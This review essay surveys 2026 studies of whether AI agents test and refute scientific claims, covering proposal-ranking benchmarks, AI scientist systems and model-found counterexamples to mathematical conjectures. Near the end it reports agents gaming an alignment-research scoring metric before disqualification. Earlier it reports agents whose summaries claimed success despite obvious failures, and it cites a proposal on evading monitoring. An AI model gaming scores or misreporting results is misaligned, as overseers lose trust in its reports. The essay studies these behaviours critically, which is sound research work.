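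The agents also picked the four to six choices they judged most threatening to each claim. The authors had not discussed 42% of these choices, so agents can point out gaps in the authors' checks. One could test whether the agents picked the right choices by comparing their picks with the choices that changed the results most once all the versions had run.

*When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026), a smaller study of ten papers, describes some of the checks that mattered most. One was a placebo test, which looks for an effect where none should exist, in this case before the outcome could have occurred. For an economics paper with a randomly assigned treatment, the agents compared the result with results from many other random assignments, and no version of the result remained significant. Both checks are established, but the agents applied them where the published conclusion was vulnerable.

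The same study suggests that agents consider fewer options than people do. When 150 agents independently analysed one set of stock-market data, they left out some methods that human teams had used for the same kind of question.

### Choosing between proposals

Agents hardly need to choose between reanalyses, because they can run them all. In the ten-paper study, the whole process cost tens of dollars per paper. Choosing matters more when each test is expensive.

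*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, including one for an experiment on whether an AI system can evade monitoring more easily if it can observe side effects of the monitoring, such as delays. Ten researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points above the other.

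Other researchers agreed with that preference an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and the other 18 models were statistically indistinguishable from chance. The margin of error is about ten percentage points, so even Fable 5 did only narrowly better than chance.

People also find these choices hard. Before the discussions, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time when low-confidence choices were included, so the 77% applies to unusually clear cases. The scores measure agreement with researchers' preferences, and nobody ran the experiments to see which were more informative.

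Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different questions. Given its overall score, it must have agreed on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals addressed the same question. Choosing between tests of one claim is more like choosing within those 18 pairs. However, Baig and colleagues found that models tended to prefer whichever proposal answered the question more directly, while the researchers were told not to focus on this. That preference might do less harm when the task is to test a particular claim, and 18 pairs are too few to conclude much.

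In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a judgement closer to falsification, whether a planned experiment can adequately test its hypothesis. They extracted 1,099 research plans from ICLR submissions, left out the results, and used the conference reviewers' scores to label each plan sound or unsound. On average, 12 models approved 91.8% of the sound plans, but also 74.0% of the unsound ones. About 63% of the plans that a typical model approved were sound, compared with about 58% of all the plans, so approval was only weak evidence of soundness.

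Telling the models to reject a plan unless it was clearly strong lowered their approval rate for unsound plans to 19.9%, but also lowered it for sound plans to 36.2%. GPT-5.4 rejected every plan. Claude Opus 4.6 handled the stricter instructions best, approving 66.4% of the sound plans and 27.8% of the unsound ones.

The conference reviewers had seen the results, which may have influenced their scores. Ho and colleagues therefore had machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the plans without seeing the results. The models still approved 64.8% of the plans that these researchers considered unsound. Only one researcher judged each plan, though, and the disagreements in TASTE show how much such judgements can vary.

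Models notice gross flaws. When Ho and colleagues inserted severe mismatches between hypothesis and experiment into 100 sound plans, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. The model was less sensitive to subtler flaws. Removing the memory module to answer the reviewer's objection would be one of these subtler flaws, because it looks like a proper test.

### Calculating which experiment is worth running

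Instead of asking a model to pick an experiment, one can calculate how much each is likely to reveal. Expected information gain is the average amount by which an experiment would reduce uncertainty about a claim. If the claim has probability p of being true, the uncertainty in bits is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The uncertainty is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and 0 when the answer is certain. The expected gain is the current uncertainty minus the average uncertainty that would remain after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is.

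In the memory example, suppose the gain is equally likely to come from the memory or from the model's larger size. The researchers can remove the memory module or replace it with an ordinary layer of the same size. If the memory caused the gain, the score should fall in both experiments.

| | Remove the module | Replace it with an ordinary layer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the score falls if memory caused the gain | 95% | 90% |
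| Chance that the score falls if size caused it | 90% | 10% |
| Probability of the memory claim if the score falls | 51.4% | 90% |
| Probability of the memory claim if it does not | 33.3% | 10% |
| Expected information gain | 0.007 bits | 0.531 bits |

The replacement leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty whatever the result, so the information gain is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. Removing the module would be somewhat informative if the score did not fall, but that happens only 7.5% of the time. On average, the replacement provides about 80 times as much information as the removal.

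*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) compares this kind of calculation with having language models pick experiments directly. Its benchmark, EDB-Bio, contains biological hypotheses, for example that a certain drug lowers the activity of a particular gene in one line of cancer cells. Each hypothesis came with 16 related experiments whose published results were hidden. The system picked one experiment at a time and then saw its result.

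The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to estimate the probability that a hypothesis is true given the evidence so far, and called the trained model Ibis0. For each possible experiment, another trained model generated one hypothetical result that supported the hypothesis it tested and one that did not. Ibis0 estimated how likely each result was and how it would change the probability of the main hypothesis. The program then chose the experiment with the highest expected gain.

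The first experiment chosen by the calculation yielded an average of 0.155 bits of information, about 2.5 times as much as the best frontier model that picked directly (0.062 bits). The models tested included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Random choice yielded 0.023 bits.

That ratio probably overstates the advantage, because Igoe and colleagues used a version of Ibis0 to measure the information gained by every method. This favours a method that picks the experiments Ibis0 predicts will be informative. When they measured how quickly the estimated probability moved towards the right answer, the calculation was only slightly ahead of Opus 5. In the drug experiments, one of the three types of data, even the information gains were statistically tied.

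When the researchers simply asked Ibis0 to pick an experiment, it did no better than the other models. Its probability estimates were good enough to support a much better choice, but it made that choice only when the calculation from those estimates was explicit. Other agents' poor picks may also come partly from how people ask for them, and a scaffold could do the calculation for the agent.

The calculation still depends on having the right failure hypothesis. Suppose an agent thinks the only alternative to the memory claim is that the 75% was luck. It would expect the score with the ordinary layer to be about 70% whether or not the claim was true, so it would rate the best experiment as nearly worthless. EDB-Bio does not test whether models can overcome this problem, because it supplies the list of experiments. It also treats every experiment as equally expensive.

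### Long lists of tests

If agents list tests well but rank them poorly, the best way to use them depends on the resources each test needs. Researchers can run all the tests that need few resources, but a true claim will sometimes fail one by chance. If 20 independent tests each have a 5% false-alarm rate, a true claim will fail at least one of them 64% of the time. Researchers would need to either set a stricter threshold for each test or report the share of tests that the claim passes.

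When tests are expensive, better ranking would help more than a longer list. Suppose an agent proposes 20 experiments, one of which would expose the flaw, and the laboratory can afford three. Picking three at random finds the flaw 15% of the time. If the agent adds 20 experiments that would not expose the flaw, the chance drops to 7.5%. For now, better ranking probably means having people choose from the agent's list. In TASTE, a single researcher's opinion was unreliable, so it may be worth having two people discuss the choice.

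Poor ranking also makes it harder to tell whether agents can invent tests. An agent may already have listed a new kind of test but ranked it low, and the test may have been scored as a miss against the answer key. If a researcher then noticed the test and saw why it would work, the researcher would deserve part of the credit for inventing it.

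## Do AI scientist systems try to break their own results?

AI scientist systems check their own work, but few of their built-in checks could refute a result. Researchers who examined agents' work step by step found that models from 2024 and 2025 often left claims untested and ignored evidence. The best models of late 2026 do much better, at least on one laboratory problem.

### What the built-in critics can reject

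The AI Scientist, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI, takes a topic in machine learning and produces a finished paper. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026) describes its last stage, the Automated Reviewer. OpenAI's model o4-mini reads the PDF, writes five reviews under the NeurIPS conference guidelines, and combines them into a decision to accept or reject. The reviews assess soundness, presentation and contribution. If the paper misreports what the system did, the reviewer can detect this only from the text.

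Lu and colleagues compared the Automated Reviewer's decisions with ICLR's. Among papers from 2025, which could not have been in o4-mini's training data, the reviewer accepted 52% of those that the conference had rejected and rejected 17% of those that it had accepted. When NeurIPS had two human committees judge the same papers, one committee accepted 17% of the papers that the other rejected and rejected 52% of those that the other accepted. The comparison is rough because the papers came from different conferences, but the Automated Reviewer clearly leans towards acceptance. Wrongly accepting a paper is the worse mistake for a system that grades its own work.

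The AI Scientist also checks its experiments. It marks an experiment as faulty if the program crashes or if a model that can read images finds a problem with the graphs, such as a missing legend. It then develops the remaining experiments that look most promising, based partly on their performance scores. This helps to get a method working, but it could also favor an experiment that scored high because test data had leaked into the training set. Later steps run ablations and repeat experiments with new random seeds, which can expose a lucky result. Both are established checks that the system's designers scheduled.

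The system can still report that an idea failed. Lu and colleagues submitted three manuscripts to an ICLR workshop, and the one that scored well enough for acceptance reported a negative result. However, the workshop had asked for negative results, and people had picked the most promising manuscripts. Other systems review their own work less. *The more you automate, the less you see* lists seven AI scientist systems and marks only one, the first version of The AI Scientist, as having a peer-review stage.

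Google's Co-Scientist criticises its hypotheses before any experiment takes place. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents that proposes hypotheses, mostly in biomedicine, and leaves the laboratory work to people. Its Reflection agent can reject a hypothesis as implausible or already known. The agent's most thorough review splits a hypothesis into its assumptions and checks each one separately. Each doubtful assumption is close to a failure hypothesis, but the agent relies on existing knowledge, which may not settle whether a new idea is true.

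Co-Scientist's Ranking agent makes hypotheses compete in simulated debates and gives each an Elo rating. The winner of a debate may simply be more novel or easier to test, so losing does not refute a hypothesis. Ratings rose as the system worked longer, but they are based on the system's own judgments. When experts ranked the output of four systems on 11 problems, Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36, compared with the 2.5 expected if the experts had no preference, which is weak evidence that the debates select better hypotheses.

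### What agents do between hypothesis and conclusion

A system may have a critic at the start and end of its process and still do careless work in between. For *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight domains. In four domains, including molecular simulation and the operation of an atomic force microscope, the agent mainly had to carry out a procedure. A fifth, planning the synthesis of a molecule, took more strategy. In the other three, the agent had to infer the structure of a molecule, the ions dissolved in a sample, or the layout of an electrical circuit.

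They then had a model label each step in a sample of traces, the written records of the runs, as a hypothesis, a test, evidence, a judgement, a belief update, or a commitment to a conclusion. The model also linked steps that depended on one another, which made it possible to find measurements that no later step used.

Suppose an agent adds chloride to a solution, sees a white solid form, and proposes that the solution contains silver. Lead would also produce a white solid, but that solid dissolves in hot water. If the agent reports silver without heating the sample, its claim is untested. If it heats the sample, sees the solid dissolve, and still reports silver, it has ignored the evidence. If it instead drops the silver hypothesis, it has changed its belief in response to the refutation.

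| Pattern | Share of traces |
|---|---|
| A hypothesis goes untested | 53% |
| The agent gathers evidence and ignores it | 68% |
| The agent never updates a belief | 71% |
| A refutation leads to a changed belief | 26% |
| Several independent tests bear on one hypothesis | 7% |

The 68% counts every trace in which an agent ignored evidence at least once, so it does not show that agents ignored most of their evidence. Some traces outside the 26% may have needed no revision, because the agent's first hypothesis was right or the task was procedural and did not call for a hypothesis. The share of refutations that agents acted on would be a better measure. Agents updated some belief in only 29% of traces, so when they did change their minds, a refutation was usually involved.

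Testing mattered most in the three domains with something hidden, yet 63% of traces there contained an untested hypothesis, compared with 53% overall. Agents ignored evidence less often in these domains than in procedural tasks (60% of traces against 82%), but they ran several independent tests of one hypothesis in at most 10% of traces in any group of domains. In the chemical example, a careful student would run independent tests by heating the sample and then trying another reagent.

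Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the traces, although it was also one of the three models studied. On 25 traces that people also labelled, it agreed with them 95.7% of the time, while the people agreed with one another 92.6% of the time. Labelling errors are therefore unlikely to explain such large percentages, though small errors can add up because a pattern spans several steps. The age of the models is a bigger limitation. Much stronger models have since replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the other two, GPT-4o (from 2024) and gpt-oss-120b (an open model from OpenAI).

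### Does the scaffold matter?

If agents test their claims too little, one remedy would be a scaffold that makes them do it. Ríos-García and colleagues doubt that this would work, because the model made far more difference to success than the scaffold did. To measure each model's ability, they asked it questions about the reasoning that each domain requires. They analysed the answers with item response theory, a method from educational testing, in which the probability of a correct answer is:

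P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The researchers then used the estimated abilities and other factors to predict success on the tasks themselves. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, the choice of task and its scope for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

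However, the two scaffolds in the study were too similar to explain much variance. One had the agent write its reasoning and commands in a single text, and the other had it issue commands in a structured format. Neither included a critic or required the agent to test its claims. The 1.5% is therefore weak evidence about the effect of a scaffold that forces the agent to try to refute its claims.

Stronger evidence comes from another experiment in the study, in which the researchers started agents partway through a task by replaying steps from an earlier successful run. When the task was to build a machine-learning program, one or two steps were enough to raise the agents' success rate. When it was to identify ions or the structure of a molecule, agents improved only if they were given all but the last step or two of the solution.

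In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026) present a scaffold built for this purpose, the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol. They tried it on questions about a fixed program that estimates the energies of crystals. GPT-5.5 had to find out which crystal structure the program assigns the lowest energy for each compound in a family, and why. They also ran the agent three times with an ordinary planning scaffold, in which it makes a plan, carries it out and revises it. In those runs, 83% of the agent's classified steps were tests and none were belief updates.

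The protocol requires the agent to register every hypothesis with a probability. Only evidence that passes a validity check can change that probability. The agent may declare a hypothesis supported at 0.8 or above and refuted at 0.2 or below, and it must give a reason for shelving any other hypothesis. Under these rules, the agent went directly from evidence to a belief update 78% of the time.

The agent did refute some hypotheses. In work on double perovskites, a family of crystals, it assigned a probability of 0.50 to a textbook explanation for how the metal atoms are arranged, and its tests lowered this to 0.14. It then proposed a refined version at 0.58 and refuted that too. According to Takahara and Mizoguchi, these failures led the agent towards an exception that became part of its final rule.

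The contrast with the planning agent partly reflects record-keeping, since that agent had no register for its beliefs and may have revised them without recording the change. The comparison is also about how the agents worked, so it does not establish that the protocol led to better answers.

A more serious worry is that the agent never overturned a hypothesis to which it had given a starting probability above 0.7. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest that the agent may have given high probabilities only to correct hypotheses, or that it may not have tested those hypotheses severely. The second explanation is harder to dismiss because hypotheses that the agent formed by merging earlier ones started at an average of 0.81, which already met the threshold for a verdict of "supported". One could test this by planting a plausible but false hypothesis in the register with a probability of 0.9 and seeing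 whether the agent overturns it.

### Whole research projects

In longer projects, agents have failed both by accepting their results too readily and by giving up their ideas too soon. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) describe four attempts to get from an idea to a finished paper with little human help, three of which failed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro planned and evaluated the work, and Claude Code, using 2025 models, ran the experiments.

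One agent was assigned to judge whether each experiment was faithful to its hypothesis and statistically valid. It relied on the experimenting agent's summaries, which often reported success despite obvious failures. In one case the system went on to test a hypothesis even though its baseline performed 95% below published results, which made any comparison meaningless. Even in the project that succeeded, a person had to point out that some of the output was degenerate. Trehan and Chopra recommend that evaluators work from the raw logs. The same advice would apply to the Automated Reviewer, which has only the finished paper.

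The agents' main mistake was different with a newer model. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the research questions of two unpublished papers and gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 six days and $3,000 worth of model use to answer each one. One question was about controlling the personas of language models, and the other was about how to detect when a table of data differs from what a model expects. The researchers who wrote the two papers graded the agents' results and rejected both.

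A subagent that saw only the PDF reviewed each of the agents' drafts. It never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the flaws that the human authors later named. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, which in Popper's terms made the claims less risky without testing them any harder. Both agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient of their outside AI reviewers.

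The agents were quick to refute their own ideas. In the project on tables, the agent tried six approaches and dropped them all within 14 hours, with 110 hours left. It then argued that no detector of the intended kind could exist. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, compared this to "proof by example", and the agent's reviewer had objected that six hand-designed statistics could not establish such a claim. Much of the testing used small or artificial datasets, so the failures were weak evidence against the ideas and even weaker evidence that nothing would work.

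In the project on personas, one agent did overturn its own main result. After the first review scored its draft 3 out of 10, the agent ran the stronger experiments that the reviewer demanded. It later gave a rival method the same training budget as its own, and the paper's main claim no longer held. An AI reviewer had found this kind of comparison missing from the NequIP paper. The check is an established one, but the agent applied it to its own best finding and reported the result.

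In the project on tables, a repeat of the experiment on a second model seemed to reverse the agent's negative finding, so the agent checked the statistics and found an error. The check was good practice, but nobody knows whether the agent would have been as careful if the repeat had agreed with its finding.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the project on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different scaffold, and saw most of the same failures. Two research questions are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. It is also unclear how good the self-reviews were, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejects everything would have got both right.

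### Newer models and a faulty simulator

The findings from the traces are partly out of date for more recent models. *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) had nine models measure the thermal properties of a plate. The agent heats the front of the plate, reads the thermometers and fits a simulator to the readings. It can design four more experiments before it reports, for each property, a range that it is 95% sure contains the true value.

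In 38 of the 93 tasks, the simulator lacks some real physics, such as a glued joint inside the plate or a conductivity that rises with temperature. The fit can still look nearly perfect. The researchers know the right answers because the "real" plate is itself a more detailed simulation. The table shows what four set-ups did on those 38 tasks:

| | Ranges that contained the truth | Named the missing physics | Ran a gentle-heating experiment | Based the answer on one dataset |
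|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99% | 89% | 50% | 94% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 66% | 70% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, default effort | 62% | 35% | 8% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 93% | 93% | 18% | 99% |

Gentle heating helps because some of the missing effects fade when the plate barely warms up. In one task, the conductivity at room temperature was 0.70, but it rose with temperature and the simulator treated it as constant. Opus, at default effort, heated the plate hard every time and reported a range of 0.80 to 1.75. Astra added gentle experiments and reported 0.68 to 0.72. Opus could have done nearly as well with the data it had, because extrapolating its two fits to zero heating gives 0.71. This resembles the ignored evidence in the traces.

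Weston and colleagues score each range by its width plus 40 times its distance from the true value, both on a log₁₀ scale. Lower scores are better. Astra's range contains the true value, so its score is its width, about 0.025. Opus's range is 0.34 wide and misses the true value by 0.058, so its score is 0.34 + 40 × 0.058, or about 2.66.

The successful models' ranges were no wider than those of the other models. In control tasks, where the simulator was right, they reported accurate values with narrow ranges, so they were not simply more doubtful. Even when Astra did not name the missing physics, its ranges contained the truth 82% of the time. An agent can therefore measure where the simulator fits well and so protect its measurement from an error it has not identified. But it would then have no failure hypothesis to give other users of the simulator.

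These results also bear on how much depends on the model and how much on the scaffold. Telling the Claude 5.5 models to widen their ranges because the simulator might be wrong changed nothing. Describing Astra's strategy to them improved their scores by a factor of 1.6 to 2.5, but the share of ranges that contained the true value rose by at most seven percentage points. Letting Opus reason for longer improved its score far more, by a factor of 28 at its second-highest effort setting, where it wrote about 13 times as much text as at default effort.

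Extra reasoning did not help every model much. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the three models in the trace study, 39% of its ranges contained the true value, rising to 45% with extended thinking. Ríos-García and colleagues were therefore probably right that the model matters more than the instructions around it, but their percentages are a poor guide to how the newest models behave.

In the same study, each agent also had to predict a measurement it was not allowed to make, at three times the permitted power and duration. On the 38 tasks with missing physics, the Claude 5.5 models predicted it within their stated range every time, even when the properties they reported were wrong. The predictions could have failed, but their success was almost no evidence that the reported properties were right. Takahara and Mizoguchi's agent checked its final rules by predicting the structures of compounds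 it had not yet examined, and those predictions may have been equally weak tests of its explanations.

### Rarely refuting and being unable to

None of these studies recorded whether an agent's tests were new. In the traces, a step counts as a test whether it follows a textbook or uses a new procedure. In SciResearch-Eval, the agents had three ready-made diagnostics, one of which compared results at different heating strengths, and an expert would try gentle heating. Astra did adapt known methods to test specific claims for particular flaws. For a plate with a hidden joint, it used thermometer readings from inside the plate to locate an unexpected drop in temperature, then estimated the conductivity from the rest of the plate.

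The traces are indirect evidence about whether agents can invent new tests. An agent that seldom revises its beliefs has little use for a new test. But agents that rarely try to refute their claims may still be able to do so when asked. POPPER's agents tested hypotheses because they were instructed to, and Opus named the missing physics far more often when it had longer to think.

The project on tables is the most direct sign that agents have difficulty devising stronger tests. The agent's reviewer had told it that its evidence was too weak, and it finished with more than half of its budget for model use unspent. Kirgis and colleagues list "constructing a stronger test of the same hypothesis" among the things the situation called for but the agents did not manage. But the agents' task was to write a publishable paper, and nobody had asked them for a new test.

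A fairer trial would stop an agent just before it commits to a conclusion and ask it for a test that could falsify that conclusion. The heated plate would suit this well, because the researchers control what is wrong with the simulator. They could remove the ready-made diagnostics, have the agent design its own, and run the agent's tests on both faulty and sound simulators. A good test would flag most of the faulty simulators and pass most of the sound ones.

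## Have agents overturned accepted claims or found failures that nobody had foreseen?

In 2026, agents refuted several claims that most experts believed, nearly all in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The best of these refutations count as claim-specific tests, and people soon reused the technique behind one against a second conjecture. In other fields, the known cases are mostly errors and loopholes.

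### Two assumptions about hard problems

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. In the list 7, −3, 12, −4, 9, the numbers 7, −3 and −4 do. The textbook method takes about n² steps for n numbers, and decades of work had made it only slightly faster. The all-pairs shortest paths problem (APSP) is to find the shortest route between every two points of a network, and the textbook method takes about n³ steps for n points. Computer scientists came to assume that no algorithm could lower either exponent. *Hardness for Triangle Problems under Even More Believable Hypotheses* (Chan, Vassilevska Williams and Xu, 2022) lists these assumptions among the three main hypotheses of fine-grained complexity, the study of exactly how much time problems require.

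Researchers used the hypotheses to explain why faster algorithms for other problems were hard to find. They proved that a faster algorithm for some problem B would also give a faster one for 3SUM, so B could not be improved unless 3SUM could.

Both hypotheses are false. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents algorithms that take about n^1.9992 steps for 3SUM and n^2.9995 for APSP. They save no time in practice, because n² is only about 1.02 times n^1.9992 for a billion numbers and the new algorithms have enormous constant factors. But the hypotheses ruled out any exponent below 2 for 3SUM and below 3 for APSP, so even these small reductions refute them.

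An Anthropic employee asked an internal Anthropic model to verify and improve cryptographic constructions that rely on a related problem being hard. The model instead developed the key algorithm, a faster way to solve the problem, writing 16 million tokens (word fragments) without human input.

The algorithm consists almost entirely of known parts. Researchers already knew how to reduce 3SUM and APSP to multiplying a tall, narrow matrix by a short, wide one when only some entries of the product are needed. Computing those entries one by one is slow, and computing the whole product wastes work on the rest. Don Coppersmith's 1982 algorithm computes the whole product by repeatedly splitting it into smaller products. The model's version follows the same steps but skips every smaller product that contributes only to unwanted entries. The hard part of the proof is showing that the wanted entries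 share most of their smaller products, so that few have to be computed.

Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other algebraic identities, without success. The identity behind Coppersmith's algorithm happens to have the right structure. The refutation is therefore a test specific to this claim, built from known techniques and based on the suspicion that most of the work is unnecessary when few entries matter.

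The two authors simplified and strengthened the algorithm. They replaced the model's own link between the matrix question and the famous problems with links from the literature. They also derived a version that answers questions about single entries as they arrive, and used it to refute three more conjectures for part of their range. Anthropic then had a model verify the main results in Lean, a program that checks proofs.

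The old hardness proofs turned out to be useful for finding fast algorithms, which nobody had intended. A proof that a fast algorithm for B would speed up 3SUM is evidence that B is hard only while 3SUM seems hard. Once someone finds a fast algorithm for B, the same proof gives a fast algorithm for 3SUM. Other problems have lost the evidence that they are hard, although no one has found faster algorithms for them. For example, the fastest known method for deciding whether three of n points in the plane lie on a line still takes about n² steps, but Alman and Vassilevska Williams now consider it an open question whether a better one exists.

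### Points at distance one

The second case began in 1946, when Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum grows barely faster than n, staying below n^(1+ε) for any fixed ε > 0 once n is large enough. An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) write in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* that perhaps most experts had believed the conjecture.

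Erdős's own example was a square grid. If neighbouring grid points are 1/5 apart, a move of three steps across and four up has length exactly 1, because 3² + 4² = 5². Moves of length 1 connect each point to 12 others, except near the edge. A spacing of 1/65 gives 36, and 1/1105 gives 108. But a finer grid needs more points to cover the same area, and the number of points at distance 1 from each point grows more slowly than any fixed power of n.

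The model's written reasoning contains a clear failure hypothesis: the best arrangements might require algebraic numbers (solutions of polynomial equations) of enormous degree, and this degree could be "a source of possible counterexamples". The grid corresponds to the simplest case, numbers of the form a + bi, which the model replaced with number systems whose degree keeps growing.

In a suitable sequence of such systems, the spacing can stay fixed while the number of unit-length moves grows exponentially with the degree. The construction projects points from a high-dimensional lattice onto the plane, keeping the chosen distances equal to 1. At a degree proportional to f, this gives at most A^f points, each with an average of at least B^f partners at distance 1, where A and B are constants above 1. For n points, the average number of partners is therefore at least n raised to the power log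 B / log A. Erdős conjectured that no such fixed, positive power was possible.

The power in the simplified proof by Alon and colleagues is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Will Sawin, one of its authors, later raised it to 0.014, according to the Mathematical Association of America's article *AI solves an 80 year old Erdos problem*.

The same article credits the model with supposing that Erdős was wrong and putting in the effort to apply known approaches until one produced a counterexample. The ingredients were largely known. Others had used the same kind of number systems to build error-correcting codes and to pack spheres, and had counted unit-length numbers in a system of fixed degree. Alon and colleagues agree that the idea of using number systems here was not altogether new, but they call the growing degree a novel ingredient and say that making the idea work involved subtleties. The refutation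 therefore took more than persistence. It is a claim-specific test, and the best documented one, because the suspicion that guided it is on record.

### A counterexample three lines long

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that take a point (x, y, z) to a new point whose coordinates are polynomials in x, y and z. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches volume near each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map can be reversed near any point. The conjecture, open since 1939, was that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the whole map can be reversed by another polynomial map.

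On July 19, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, posted a counterexample found with Claude Fable 5. It appears in *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026):

f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere. To refute the conjecture, it is enough to find two points that the map sends to the same place. The point (0, 0, −1/4) goes to (−1/4, 0, 0), since every term except the z in f₁ disappears. At the point (1, −3/2, 13/2), both 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy equal −1/2, so:

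f₁ = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

f₂ = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

f₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

Both points end up in the same place, so nothing can reverse the map.

Mathematicians disagreed about how impressive this was. Andrew Blumberg said the counterexample "tells us essentially nothing", because there are a lot of polynomials and machines can easily check them all (quoted from Mashable in The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery*). Bartosz Naskręcki replied in effect that such a search takes real insight (The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*).

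Simple arithmetic supports Naskręcki. Three general polynomials of the same degrees as these (7, 6 and 5) have 260 coefficients in total. Even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10¹²⁴ combinations, far too many for any computer to check, so something must have narrowed the search.

Mathematicians have also explained and generalized the counterexample. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, recounts that Gallagher produced an infinite family of counterexamples a day later, and that Speyer explained them geometrically on July 23. The map sweeps along the tangent lines of a curve. Gao extended this idea to every dimension above two, with Fable 5 assisting in the proofs. The two-dimensional conjecture remains open.

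This case ranks below the other two as a test because everyone knew what a counterexample would have to do. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* quotes a 2017 forum post predicting that a smart undergraduate might simply write one down. The formula is new, but the method for checking it is established. We also cannot tell from the formula alone whether the model had a specific suspicion about where the conjecture would fail.

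### Are agents better at refuting than at proving?

The Schneier on Security essay *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026) sorts recent AI advances in mathematics into counterexamples and novel applications of known techniques. The unit distance result belongs to both groups.

However, some of the most important recent results are proofs. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people with heavy AI assistance, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. On November 20, Alpöge and internal Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

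Refuting a claim is also not very different from proving one. The model that refuted the 3SUM hypothesis constructed a faster algorithm and proved that it works, which is what it would have done if nobody had stated the hypothesis. This kind of success does not require an unusual talent for finding what is wrong with a claim.

### Errors in an answer key

Agents have also found mistakes in work that specialists considered finished. The physicist Suvrat Raju and a colleague collected 50 theoretical physics problems whose solutions had never been published, so that no model could have memorised them. Each problem takes a leading physicist about a day to solve. Understanding AI's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to solve nearly 90% of them.

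Raju's team gave Astra the official solutions to the rest and asked where it had gone wrong. Astra replied that the errors were in the official solutions and identified them. After these corrections, it had answered 49 of the 50 problems correctly, which implies that about one in ten official answers was wrong.

Comparing two derivations of the same result is an established check, but this case is notable because Astra had been told that the mistake was its own. It could easily have invented an error in its own work to agree with the specialists. In the studies with planted errors, by contrast, the models were instructed to find fault with a text.

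It also had its own derivation to compare with theirs. A critic of an experimental paper rarely has an independent result to compare, because getting one would mean repeating the experiment.

### Weaknesses that agents exploit

An evaluation relies on the claim that a high score means good work. An entry that earns a high score in some other way is a counterexample. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a study of AI systems that try to improve training methods, reports that some agents gamed the scoring and that the researchers detected and disqualified those entries.

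The agents found these weaknesses because they were under pressure to score highly. Nobody had asked them to criticise the evaluation. Such pressure can be a useful test of a measurement because it makes an agent try many routes to a high score, including unintended ones. But the agent exposes a flaw by exploiting it, and someone else has to notice. Here, the researchers noticed the flaws and judged that the high scores did not count.

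It is also unclear whether anyone had foreseen the weaknesses, since Anthropic did not say in its announcement whether its researchers had. The case shows that agents can find weaknesses in an evaluation, but not that they can find ones nobody had thought of.

### Looking for flaws in a simulated laboratory

When researchers asked an agent directly to look for unknown flaws, the results were modest. *TwinLab-Bench* (Wan and Zhu, 2026) simulates real laboratories using their notebooks and data. An agent describes an experiment in ordinary language, and a second agent returns readings taken from the laboratory's records or calculated by programs based on those records. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 45 out of 100 across the 52 tasks.

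On four of the tasks, Wan and Zhu asked Claude Opus 5.5 mainly to find flaws in the simulation. They then checked every reported flaw against the record of the session and the program that produced the reading:

| Verdict | Reported flaws |
|---|---|
| True flaw | 13 |
| Acceptable limit of the simulation | 11 |
| False alarm | 15 |
| Total | 39 |

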